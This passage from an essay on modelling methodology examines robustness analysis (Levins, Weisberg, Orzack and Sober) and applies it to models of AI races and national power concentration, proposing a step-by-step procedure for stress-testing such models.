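One of Levins's examples was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. He derived it from a model with two distinct environments and from another with a continuous range of them. Both models assumed that evolution moves towards the best outcome and ignored genetics, so he added a model with a simple genetic system, and the claim still held.

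He contrasted this with the claim that a species that can reproduce faster will have a smaller average population. A standard growth equation supports the claim, but adding one term for predators can reverse it. If predators remove a constant share p of the population each year, the population settles at K(1 − p/r), where K is the number the environment can support and r is the growth rate. The population therefore settles at a higher level when r is higher.

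Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement among models is not evidence that their shared result is true. If we know that at least one of the models is true, a result that follows from all of them must be true. But if all the models are false, or we don't know whether any is true, their agreement doesn't guarantee that the result is true. Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, quotes their complaint that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition".

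This is a serious objection for models of AI power, because all of them are false in some respect. Ten race models could all predict that rivals will take large risks only because all ten assume an enormous prize for the winner, and an eleventh model with the same assumption would add no evidence for that prediction.

Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, replied that robustness analysis identifies a conditional claim, that a certain result follows if a certain structure is present, other things being equal, but doesn't by itself confirm the result. He illustrated this with the standard model of predators and prey, in which the average ratio of predators to prey is rb/m, where r is the growth rate of the prey, b is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring, and m is the death rate of the predators.

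Suppose r is 1, b is 0.1 and m is 0.5, which gives five prey for every predator. A pesticide that harms both species might lower r to 0.8 and raise m to 0.7, which gives about nine prey for every predator. The pesticide therefore helps the prey relative to the predators, and this result still holds if the modeller limits the number of prey that the environment can support. But even a slight limit removes the model's prediction that both populations will rise and fall for ever.

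To apply such a conditional claim to a real case, we need evidence that the structure exists there and that nothing else interferes. In Sytsma's equations, for example, a lead grows if feedback is stronger than diffusion. Deriving the same conclusion from a dozen other models would not show whether feedback will be stronger than diffusion in the real world.

In a 2025 paper, Orzack, Sober and Brian McLoone renewed the objection. They argue that "this model implies this result" is a truth of logic, and that learning a truth of logic can't be evidence about the world. Lehtinen replies in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that real modellers don't know in advance everything their assumptions imply. If they discover that they can drop a false assumption and still get the result, they have reason to be more confident that the result depends on the remaining ones. But he thinks the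 gain in confidence may never be very large.

Lehtinen also describes how observations can strengthen the argument. Climate models reproduce the observed warming of about 1°C when they include rising carbon dioxide, but typically not when they leave it out. The same core assumptions predict future warming, so the past record indirectly supports the forecast. Models of AI power have no comparable record, because no country has yet gained lasting dominance through AI. Researchers could still test parts of them, for example by checking whether the rate of copying in a model reproduces the lag between the best closed AI systems and those that anyone can download.

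### A shared assumption in the race models

The race models of Abraham and colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* all predict that players will slow down if the danger is great enough. This result might seem robust because the models differ in many ways.

But all three assume that the players optimise. Levins added a genetic model because his first two models shared a similar assumption, and the equivalent step here is to look at evidence about players who may not optimise. In the online race experiment, people facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than people facing 60%. The agreement among the three models therefore supports only the claim that danger slows players down if they understand it and respond to it. It doesn't establish how governments or firms will respond.

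Modellers also simplify for different reasons, and a critic should ask which reason applies. In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), Weisberg distinguishes simplifications that make a problem solvable, which modellers hope to remove later, from those that leave out factors that make no important difference. He also describes a third practice, using several models that each distort the subject in a different way. *Forty years of 'the strategy'* (2006) interprets Levins's essay as mainly a defence of this practice.

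The assumption of fixed capabilities in Armstrong and colleagues' model is easiest to defend as a way to make the problem solvable, and later modellers have partly dropped it. If someone leaves out domestic politics on the grounds that it doesn't affect rivalry between states, we should ask for evidence, because the resistance example shows that it can affect that rivalry a great deal.

### A procedure for checking a model

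The following steps combine Weisberg's approach with the problems found in models of AI power. The example again uses a leader that starts 22% richer, with β and ρ at 0.3 and both decay rates at 0.2.

1. **Name the outcome.** "AI will concentrate power" is too vague to check. "The leading country's income advantage will be larger in 20 years than it is now" can turn out to be false. In the example, the leader ends up 4.4 times as rich as the follower, so the model predicts that the advantage will grow.

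2. **Relax one assumption at a time.** If internal resistance cuts ρ to 0.18, the leader is about 1.5 times as rich after 20 years. If faster copying raises both decay rates to 0.26 instead, it is about 1.6 times as rich. The advantage still grows in both cases, though much more slowly.

3. **Relax the assumptions in pairs.** With both changes together, the leader is only 1.12 times as rich after 20 years, which is less than at the start. An analyst who tested each change separately would have called the conclusion robust.

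4. **Report where the conclusion reverses.** With decay rates of 0.2, a lead eventually shrinks if ρ is below about 0.13. With decay rates of 0.26, it shrinks if ρ is below about 0.23. These thresholds are more useful than a statement that the result is "sensitive to ρ", because readers can compare them with their own estimates.

5. **Separate results from the choice of inputs.** The share of Sytsma's simulations that ended in extreme dominance depended largely on the range he chose for one parameter. Scenarios can have the same problem. CFG's *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios from a European think tank, uses centralised or decentralised development as one of its two main variables. Counting the scenarios in which power is concentrated therefore tells us nothing about how likely concentration is.

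6. **Say in advance what would count against the model.** In the example, both gaps should grow by about a tenth each year. An analyst could write down now that ρ is probably below 0.3 if the deployment gap shrinks for three years while the technology gap stays the same. The analyst should also list acceptable excuses, such as a war or a financial crisis, before anybody needs one.

The range of values tested matters as much as the number of tests. Sytsma varied the main parameters of his illustrative cases by 20% in either direction, and the kind of outcome stayed the same in almost every run. In one case, β and ρ are 0.9, so a 20% cut leaves them at 0.72. With decay rates of 0.2 and plentiful hardware, a lead keeps growing until β and ρ both fall to 0.2. The test shows that the outcome doesn't depend on exact values, but it covers little of the range from 0 to 1 that Sytsma considers possible.

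### The cost of realism

A modeller could instead try to replace the simplifications with more realistic assumptions. An agent-based model simulates many separate actors, each following its own rules, and the modeller observes what they do together. Such a model could include ministries that bargain, firms that copy each other and officials who settle for the first acceptable plan.

Each detail added to a model requires numbers that nobody has. Suppose a model has two states with five factions each. If every faction can influence every other, the model needs 90 numbers for the strength of that influence, and more for what the factions want. No data set records how strongly a finance ministry influences a security agency on AI policy. By adjusting enough of these numbers, a modeller could probably reproduce any past event, and two versions that fit the past equally well could produce opposite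 forecasts.

Even a small model can have this problem. In Sytsma's equations, a lead grows by 10% a year if β is 0.9 and ρ is 0.1, or the reverse. Someone who saw only the growing income gap couldn't tell which case applied. Now suppose a new regulation lowers ρ by 0.05. The lead's doubling time rises from 7 years to 57 in the first case, but to less than 8 in the second. Measuring the technology and deployment gaps would distinguish the cases, because the technology gap is three times the deployment gap in the first and a third of it in the second. With 90 unknown numbers, it would be much harder to know what to measure.

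Adding detail to a model also doesn't necessarily remove the key assumption that each country is a single actor. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) describe how two rival nations compete for AI chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. Each resource can run short, and some take a long time to expand, so a country with plenty of chips may still lack the power to run them. This is much more realistic than a single capability score. But the model still treats each nation as one actor, and it is so far a diagram of causes rather than a simulation. A simulation that gave each of the five resources a starting amount, a cost and a construction time in both countries would need 30 numbers. Clancy and Naugle also assume that growth will level off as resources run short, so their graphs of slowing growth aren't evidence that it will.

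An easier option is to summarise many details in one number. Levins calls such numbers sufficient parameters and gives the example of "fitness" in genetics, which stands for many facts about an organism. In the resistance example, ρ summarises internal politics. An analyst can study the effect of resistance by lowering ρ, without modelling unions or regulators. But if ρ turns out to be low, the analyst can't tell from the number alone whether unions, regulators or a lack of trained staff are responsible, and so can't use it to advise a government on what to change.

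Treating a country as a single actor can be good enough for studying whether one state could dominate others, because internal politics matters there mainly through its effect on how fast a country adopts AI. It doesn't work for studying a seizure of power within a country, where the analyst wants to know who would win. That model needs separate people or groups, but it can start with a few. A leader, the supporters the leader depends on and the officials who could refuse an order are enough to study whether AI staff would make a coup easier. The modeller can then add another group only if it might change the answer and somebody could find out how it would behave.
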